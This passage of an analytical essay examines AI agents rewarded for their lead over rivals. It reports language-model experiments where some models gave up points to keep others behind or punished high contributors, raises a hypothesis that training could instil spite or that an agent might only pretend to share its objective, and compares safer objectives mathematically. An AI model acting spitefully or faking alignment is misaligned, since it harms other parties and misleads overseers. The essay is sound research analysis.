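In the first table, both sides lose 7 points by moving from B to D, so a lead-seeker has no reason to prefer B to D. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn. They gave up a point to avoid being behind, but they weren't indifferent to both models losing 7 points.

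A lead-seeker with a tie-break would also choose B from the first table, but it would choose D from the second. Claude and DeepSeek still chose B there. Their choices fit both a never-behind agent and an agent that subtracts between 0.2 and about 0.67 times the other's payoff from its own.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Claude and DeepSeek as ethically rigid, and they call Mistral Small 3.2 cooperative because it chose B from the first table and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. But A gives both sides more than B does, and the gap between the two sides is the same size. A model that chooses B gives up a better outcome for both sides to keep the other side from being ahead. The researchers do warn that ethical language can hide a competitive choice.

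In one case, GPT-5-mini chose B and wrote that A would give it the most points but leave it worse off than the other model, while C and D had the same advantage as B but fewer points. The paper lists this as an example of reasoning without envy, although the model rejected the highest payoff because its rival would get more.

Llama 4 Maverick came closest to lead-seeking. With the second table, it moved to options that lowered its own score but lowered the other model's score more. Qwen3-30B switched from A to C after being told of an aggressive move, giving up 4 points. In the first table, B would have given it the same lead for a loss of only 1 point. Giving up the extra 3 points is consistent with lead-seeking, but also with retaliation.

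Confusion is a possible explanation here too. In one conversation, DeepSeek switched to an option that gave it -3 and the other model -4, and said this left it one point behind, when it was one point ahead. Option B would have given it more points and a bigger lead.

Nobody told these models to win, but the prompt described a 100-point evaluation and repeatedly drew attention to the other model. Claude called the task "a competitive evaluation". The experiment therefore shows that some models compete when a situation looks like a contest, not that they compete unprompted. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

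The same researchers gave the models questionnaires about envy, and average ratings on one of them ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. These ratings are weak evidence because the questions already describe envious feelings. One asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to respond to the statement that it is "hard to bear" when GPT-5-mini is more intelligent. Gemini replied that being surpassed by a lesser model was infuriating, yet on another questionnaire it rated itself more modestly than any other model did. Ramamoorthy and colleagues caution that models may report emotions they don't have.

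In a related test, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions. The parties' interests don't conflict in 28 of the stories, and in those every model chose the action that was best for everyone at least 96% of the time. This is evidence against lead-seeking only in stories where the other action would have put the model ahead.

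In the stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models ranged from 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus). A low score there isn't evidence of lead-seeking, because defecting also raises a player's own payoff.

Some models harm others in ways that neither motive explains well. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contribute to a common fund and can then pay to reduce one another's points. Some punished the highest contributors, starting in the first round, when there was no earlier behavior to react to. High contributors have usually kept the least for themselves, so an agent worried about falling behind would punish someone else. The largest model mentioned, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors instead.

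### Is there a lasting preference?

An agent with a lasting preference for a lead should pursue it under any description of the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares how three AI models play four games with a story about business and with one about sharing with friends. In all four, a player who defects against a cooperator gets ahead, so a lead-seeker would defect under either story. The paper estimates, from cooperation rates that other researchers had published, that the friendly story raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points.

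*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number. This doesn't change which action gives a player more points or a larger lead, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative.

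These results make it hard to infer a fixed preference from any single experiment, including *neuralFOMO*. They don't rule out a weak preference that other influences often override. They also show that a model may not follow a competitive instruction the way its user expects.

### Could training create one?

Macé and colleagues describe how training might produce a lasting preference for harming rivals. If engineers keep whichever of several agents scores highest, selection can favour agents that harm the others, as it did with the farmers who copied each other. Such an agent might harm its rivals only in order to win, or it might have come to value the harm itself. Both kinds of agent would do equally well in training, and the difference would appear only later, in a setting where harming a rival doesn't help an agent win.

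They describe other ways the same result can arise. A reputation for spite can make rivals back down, as it did for the manager who hated losing. A model that learns from human behaviour may pick up people's vengefulness, or negotiators' habit of overestimating how much their interests conflict.

Training may also fail to correct a harmful tendency because the agent never acts on it. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that keep the peace by threatening endless punishment. If the threat always works, no agent ever carries it out, so training never penalises its harshness. A tendency to accept shared ruin could go uncorrected in the same way. A match of *Dota 2* always has a winner, so a program can't learn from it about outcomes in which both sides lose everything.

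All this is a hypothesis, and Macé and colleagues have doubts about it. They say it is very unclear how an AI's goals would depend on its training environment if attempts to give it the right goals had failed. Habits from early training might become lasting goals, but engineers would then have to predict both the habits and the resulting goals. If early habits don't last, the final training objective matters more, but an agent might only pretend to share it.

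The language-model experiments above don't test the hypothesis, because they vary a model's instructions and circumstances, not its training. Researchers could test it better by training copies of one model on the same games, rewarding some for their own points and others for their lead. They would then tell all the copies to maximise their own points and give them choices like those in Game H4. If only the copies rewarded for their lead kept giving up points to hold others back, that would be evidence that the training had given them a preference of their own.

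## Which other objectives avoid the problem?

Someone who wants an agent to compete hard can reward it for something other than its lead. A good replacement would rank flourishing above ruin without making the agent easy for a rival to exploit. This table compares the lead with eight alternatives on three outcomes: flourishing at (100, 100), shared ruin at (-100, -100), and unequal ruin at (-50, -100), which is bad for both sides but worse for the rival.

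| What the agent maximises | Flourishing | Shared ruin | Unequal ruin | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead | 0 | 0 | 50 | Unequal ruin |
| Own payoff minus 0.9 times the rival's | 10 | -10 | 40 | Unequal ruin |
| Own payoff minus 0.5 times the rival's | 50 | -50 | 0 | Flourishing |
| Its share of the total | 50% | 50% | 33% | Flourishing or shared ruin |
| Its chance of winning | Draw | Draw | Win | Unequal ruin |
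| Its lead, up to 10 points | 0 | 0 | 10 | Unequal ruin |
| Its lead, if neither side falls below -20 | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Flourishing |
| Own payoff | 100 | -100 | -50 | Flourishing |
| Own payoff plus a third of the rival's | 133 | -133 | -83 | Flourishing |

Any score that depends only on the lead is the same for shared flourishing and shared ruin, because the lead is zero in both. This rules out winning and the capped lead as objectives. The other objectives all use information besides the lead.

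### Subtracting part of the rival's payoff

The smallest change is to subtract less. The agent's score becomes

own payoff − k × rival's payoff,

where k is the rivalry weight, which runs from 0 for a self-interested agent to 1 for a lead-seeker. Flourishing scores 100 − 100k and shared ruin scores -100 + 100k, so an agent with any k below 1 prefers flourishing. Unequal ruin scores -50 + 100k, which beats flourishing if

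-50 + 100k > 100 − 100k,

or k > 0.75.

More generally, suppose both sides lose M and the rival loses a further g. The agent's own loss lowers its score by M, and the rival's loss raises it by k(M + g). The agent accepts the disaster if the second number is larger, which means that

g > M(1 − k)/k.

| Rivalry weight (k) | Extra loss to the rival that makes the agent accept a loss of 100 to both |
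|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 900 |
| 0.5 | More than 100 |
| 0.75 | More than 33.3 |
| 0.9 | More than 11.1 |
| 0.99 | More than 1.01 |
| 1 | Anything above 0 |

We can think of k as the most that the agent will pay, in its own points, to take one point from its rival.

With k below 1, the agent's choice depends on the size of a shared disaster. The earlier gamble offered an even chance of the agent gaining one point or both sides losing M points, and a lead-seeker accepted it however large M was. An agent with k = 0.9 accepts only if M is below 10, and one with k = 0.99 only if M is below 100.

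The farmers with the burst channel also behave differently if both have k = 0.9. Each still neglects the channel when the neighbour maintains it, because that scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 instead of 0.4. But when the neighbour neglects it, a farmer does better by maintaining it, which scores −0.8, than by letting the farms flood, which scores −100. This is a game of chicken, and one of them will maintain the channel if they can agree on which. If they can't, there is an equilibrium in which each neglects the channel at random about 0.7% of the time, so the farms flood about one time in 20,000, whereas with two lead-seekers they flood every time.

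This protection can fail in two ways. First, a disaster may hurt the rival far more than the agent. An agent with k = 0.2 is mostly self-interested, but it would choose (-50, -1000) over (100, 100), because the rival's loss of 1,100 is worth 220 to it and its own loss is only 150. Any k above zero permits some trade of this kind. Second, the effect of k depends on the units. If someone sets k at 0.6 but measures the rival's payoff in units half as large as intended, the rival's numbers double, so the agent acts as if k were 1.2 and prefers shared ruin to shared success.

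### The argument over relative gains

Scholars of international relations have argued about the size of this weight, though they write it differently. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) defends the realist position described earlier. As Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, presents Grieco's formula, a state values a deal at

own payoff − K × (partner's payoff − own payoff),

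where K is the state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. This equals (1 + K) times its own payoff minus K times its partner's. Dividing by 1 + K doesn't change the state's ranking of outcomes, so its rivalry weight is

k = K/(1 + K).

A K of 1 corresponds to a k of 0.5, a K of 3 to 0.75 and a K of 19 to 0.95. No finite K gives a k of 1, so a state that follows the formula always has some reason to avoid shared ruin, however much it worries about gaps.

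Grieco writes that a state will turn down a deal if it expects its partners to gain more, even if its own absolute gains would be large, but Lieshout shows that Grieco's formula doesn't imply this. Suppose a deal gives a state 25 units and its partner 60. With K = 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts, although a lead-seeker would refuse. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state may hate to see an ally gain more than it does, but will still join the alliance if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy.

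Robert Powell questioned whether the weight is a preference. His 1991 essay, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, links states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. The political science post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this to how economists treat firms. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it's a monopolist or one of many competitors, and they explain its different behaviour by the difference in its market. Similarly, how much a state cares about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, so we should explain that concern instead of assuming it.

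This is a good reason not to build a fixed k into an agent. Suppose a government chooses k = 0.9 because it fears a war. The agent will refuse a trade worth 10 to its own side and 12 to the other, since 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8, and it will keep refusing such trades even after the danger has passed. A self-interested agent that took the risk of war into account would then start accepting them.

The post also makes a stronger claim, which it credits to R. Harrison Wagner, that states fight over things they can divide, such as territory, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. This is true of the division itself, so the value of k makes no difference there. But a war can destroy much of what the states are dividing, and then k matters a great deal.

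### When does the weight prevent cooperation?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains makes cooperation between two states harder. He argues that this concern matters much less if their situation wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with, and less still if there are more than two states.

We can see the first point with the two robbers from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the police keep arresting them, and each refuses to confess unless the other has ever confessed, in which case both confess from then on. A robber who confesses first saves two years now but loses three years at every later arrest. With a rivalry weight, the robber also enjoys the other's ten-year sentence. Refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of another arrest is at least

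(2 + 8k)/(5 + 5k).

That is 40% if the robbers are self-interested, 80% if k is 0.5 and 97% if k is 0.9. If k is 1, even certainty isn't enough, because confessing first gives a robber a ten-year lead that later arrests don't reduce.

The farmers' original game, without the flood, involves no conflict between them. Until k reaches two-thirds, maintaining the channel is still the best response to a neighbour who maintains it, so a moderate k does no harm if the farmers trust each other. Above two-thirds, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neglect is dominant even though both farmers still prefer the outcome in which both maintain the channel.

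If a state's score is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals, the number of rivals matters, because a deal with one of several rivals changes only part of that average. The trade worth 10 to a state and 12 to its partner lowers the state's score by 2 if the partner is its only rival. With two rivals, the partner's 12 points raise the average by only 6, so the trade raises the state's score by 4.

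In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal avoids the realist argument through his assumptions instead of confronting it, and Snidal answers with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) contends that the result depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. The calculation above does depend on the state giving its rivals equal weight. If one rival counted for 90% of the comparison, a trade with that rival would lower the state's score by 0.8, and the state would refuse it however many other rivals there were.

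More rivals make it easier for a state to trade, but if k is 1, the state is still indifferent to a catastrophe that harms every state by the same amount.

### A share of the total

An agent could try to maximise its share of the combined payoff,

own payoff / (own payoff + rival's payoff).

Rewarding the agent's share of the total payoff does not penalize a loss that shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion. If a disaster destroys 99% of what each side has, (110, 100) becomes (1.1, 1), and the agent's share stays at 52%. Rewarding the agent's lead would at least penalize this disaster, because the lead falls from 10 to 0.1.

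Equal losses raise the share of whichever side is ahead. If the agent has 110 and its rival has 100, and each loses 90, they are left with 20 and 10, and the agent's share rises from 52% to 67%. An agent that wants a larger share therefore has a reason to cause that loss, while a lead-seeker does not. The side that is behind has a reason to prevent it, since its share falls to 33%.

The share stops making sense when payoffs are zero or negative. At (0, 0) we would have to divide by zero. At (-50, -100) the agent's share is 33%, but at (-100, -50) it is 67%, so the agent prefers to suffer more than its rival. Adding 1,000 to every payoff would keep these numbers positive, but flourishing and shared ruin would then both give a share of 50%. The unequal ruin at (-50, -100) would give 51%, so the agent would choose it over flourishing.

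The share does have one advantage over the lead. When payoffs are positive and certain, it doesn't require a common unit for the two sides, because doubling the rival's units changes every share but not their order. It still requires knowing where zero is on each side's scale.

*Relative profit maximization in duopoly* (Satoh and Tanaka, 2015) compares maximising share with maximising lead for two firms selling similar but not identical products. If the firms have the same costs, both objectives lead to the same behaviour. If one has lower costs, it produces more, and the other less, when both maximise their share than when both maximise their lead.

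Suppose one firm earns 20 and the other earns 10. If the weaker firm loses 1, or 10% of its profit, the stronger firm's share rises as much as if its own profit had grown by 10%, or 2. The stronger firm therefore acts as if its rivalry weight were 2, and the weaker firm acts as if its weight were one-half. In general, each firm's weight is its own profit divided by its rival's.

To apply the two economists' formulas, suppose each firm's price is 13 minus its own output minus half its rival's output, and each unit costs the first firm 1 to make and the second firm 3.

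| What both firms maximise | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 5.1, 3.7 | 25.7, 13.9 |
| Lead | 6, 5 | 21, 10 |
| Share of total profit | 7.1, 4.1 | 20.3, 9.7 |

Both firms earn least when they compete for a share. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the firms' interests are still exactly opposed. Satoh and Tanaka suggest that the share may more realistically describe industries where firms fight over market share, such as brewing and car-making. Their calculation assumes that both firms make a profit, so it doesn't cover a price war that ruins them.

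### Winning, and winning by enough

A simpler objective is to win. The agent scores 1 if it finishes ahead, 0 if it finishes behind and one-half for a draw, regardless of the size of the gap. An agent at (100, 90) gains nothing by lowering its rival's score to 40, unless it needs the margin to be sure of winning. But the agent will accept any loss in order to win. It prefers (-999, -1000) to a draw at (100, 100), and it rates a win at (100, 99) the same as one at (-999, -1000).

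A losing agent is especially dangerous under this rule. At (100, 110) it scores 0, so it prefers shared ruin, which counts as a draw. Even if a draw counted as a loss, the agent would prefer a 1% chance of winning with a 99% chance of destroying both sides over a certain loss by one point.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on tournaments describes a milder version of this problem. If only the top places win a prize, a strategy with a 10% chance of finishing first with 100 points, and otherwise finishing last with none, can be more attractive than one that reliably earns 90 points and finishes between tenth and twentieth. The reliable strategy earns nine times as many points on average.

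We could instead keep the agent's lead as its score but cap the score at, say, 10 points. The agent would then have no reason to seek a lead above 10. Earlier, a lead-seeker at (110, 100) gave up a safe lead of 10 for a plan with a 10% chance of a lead of 110 and a 90% chance of (0, 0). With the cap, that plan's expected score is only 1, so the agent keeps its safe lead.

A cap also gives two such agents something to agree on. Both would rather be level than toss a coin for a lead of 20, because the winner of the toss would score 10 and the loser -20. They still have no shared interest in survival. A capped agent rates (100, 90) and (-990, -1000) the same, because its lead is 10 in both. If it is behind, the cap doesn't affect it at all, and at (100, 110) it prefers (0, 0), just as an ordinary lead-seeker does. (If the agent maximised its own payoff after reaching the cap, it would be a never-behind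 agent with a safety margin.)

### A floor under the contest

A more direct approach is to forbid plans that are too likely to end in disaster. We could tell the agent never to choose a plan with more than a 1% chance of leaving either side below -20, and to maximise its lead among the remaining plans. This rule excludes both kinds of ruin in the table, and the agent chooses flourishing.

But the rule doesn't prevent losses above the floor. The agent would choose (-10, -15) over (100, 100), because both outcomes are allowed and the first gives it a lead of 5. Raising the floor to 50 would exclude that outcome, but the agent would still choose (60, 55) over (100, 100). And if both sides were already at 40 with no quick way to reach 50, the higher floor would forbid every option, including doing nothing. The rule would need a fallback, such as choosing the plan with the lowest risk.

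The agent also has no reason to keep the risk well below the 1% limit if taking more risk would increase its expected lead at all. It would choose a plan with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe over one with no risk to increase its expected lead from 5 to 5.01. If the limit applies to each plan separately, an agent that carries out 100 such plans has about a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. The limit therefore has to cover everything the agent does over some long period, and if several agents can each cause the same catastrophe, one limit has to cover their combined risk.

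Safety then depends on how well the agent estimates risks. Suppose it considers 20 plans that all have a true risk of 5%, and it has a one in ten chance of mistakenly putting each plan's risk below 1%. If its mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one forbidden plan will look acceptable. If risky plans tend to offer larger leads, the agent will probably choose one that it has misjudged. An agent that searches through more plans will make more of these mistakes.

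The agent has little reason to correct these errors. Once it estimates that a plan's risk is below the limit, the plan is already allowed, and checking again might rule it out. So whoever sets such a rule should have someone else estimate the risks, preferably someone who gains nothing from the agent's lead. They should also say whether the limit covers dangers that the agent didn't create. If it doesn't, the agent can still choose not to call the fire brigade when a fire it didn't start is spreading through both its own house and its rival's.

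A rival can exploit the rule too. If it knows that the agent must keep the risk of disaster below 1%, it can threaten to raise the risk to 2% unless the agent gives way. The agent has to yield even if the demand is outrageous, because the rule doesn't let it weigh the size of the demand against the extra risk.

### Giving up the rivalry

An agent that maximises its own payoff ranks the three outcomes as we would want, and so does one that gives its rival's payoff positive weight. But both lose competitive strength. We can measure this with the earlier duopoly, in which the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. This table gives the profit of the agent's firm when each side knows the other's objective.

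| What the agent maximises | Against its own kind | Against a profit-seeker | Against a lead-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Its profit minus half of the rival's | 11.5 | 17.6 | 6.75 |
| Its profit | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Its profit plus a third of the rival's | 17.3 | 13.5 | 8 |

As in the owners' game of chicken, a firm that gives up the rivalry earns 2 points less against a profit-seeker but avoids earning nothing against a lead-seeker. An owner who doesn't know which kind of rival to expect therefore has good reason to hire a profit-seeker.

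Generous agents do best among themselves, because each limits its output to avoid lowering the other's price. They are also the easiest to exploit. Against a generous agent, a profit-seeking rival raises its output from 4 to 4.5 and earns 20.25, while the agent earns 13.5. An agent that valued its rival's payoff as highly as its own would be in an even worse position, since it would give up 99 points to give its rival 100. The lead-seeker described earlier made the opposite, spiteful trade, giving up 99 points to reduce its rival's total by 100.

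An agent can protect itself without trying to beat its rival. Tit for tat, a strategy submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first in Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. Someone who judged strategies by their lead in each match would therefore never have picked it. Tit for tat does well by earning a good score in many matches and limiting exploitation to one round at a time.

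### Changing who competes with whom

The organiser of a contest can sometimes change how it ranks participants without changing their wish to win. Oesterheld proposes this for tournaments between programs, where a participant can rise in the ranking by harming an opponent. He thinks the simplest remedy, paying participants for each point they earn, is impractical, though it resembles how engineers could select AI systems on their absolute performance. The organisers would be paying people just for entering, an entry fee might bring the tournament under gambling law, and the organisers couldn't control the prestige that comes with a high rank.

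His solution is to split the participants at random into two groups, A and B. Each strategy in A plays every strategy in B, and none plays within its own group. The organisers then rank the members of A only against one another, by the points they earned against B, and do the same for B.

Suppose Ann is ranked within group A and Bob within group B. If Ann makes Bob lose 100 points, Bob falls in B's ranking but Ann's place in A's stays the same, so she won't give up even one point to do it. If Ann and Bob both crash and lose 1,000 points, Ann falls behind everyone in A whose match went better. So although she only wants to win, she has a strong reason to avoid a shared catastrophe with Bob.

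Oesterheld points to the same idea in other settings. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can lower the price they pay by understating what the item is worth to them. Conference organisers can avoid asking researchers to review papers that compete with their own. In each case, the organiser removes the link between what someone does and the reward for doing it badly.

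Splitting the tournament makes its results less reliable. With 40 participants, a strategy faces only the 20 in the other group instead of all 39 opponents. (Oesterheld says 19, but each group would have 20 members.) If we treat the opponents as a random sample, the typical error in a strategy's average score rises by about 40%. This problem is smaller in larger tournaments, but splitting them is also less useful, because harming one opponent out of hundreds rarely improves anyone's rank.

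Outsiders can also undo the split. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run an ordinary tournament with them and announce a different winner. If participants expect that ranking to carry prestige, they have a reason to be spiteful again. Publishing only the scores doesn't fully solve this, because people can compare scores across the two groups. The organisers could subtract each group's winning score from all the scores in that group. But if both groups contained the same simple strategy, such as one that always defects, a reader could use it to align the two lists. The organisers could publish only the rankings, but then nobody could tell a narrow second place from a distant one, and participants would have even more reason to gamble on coming first.

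The method needs an organiser who can decide who meets whom, and enough participants to fill two groups. Engineers who train many programs together can meet both conditions, but nobody can arrange for two hostile countries to compete only with countries they never deal with. Even in a tournament, the split protects only against losses confined to some matches. If one program crashed the whole tournament and all 40 participants lost the same number of points, the rankings would not change.
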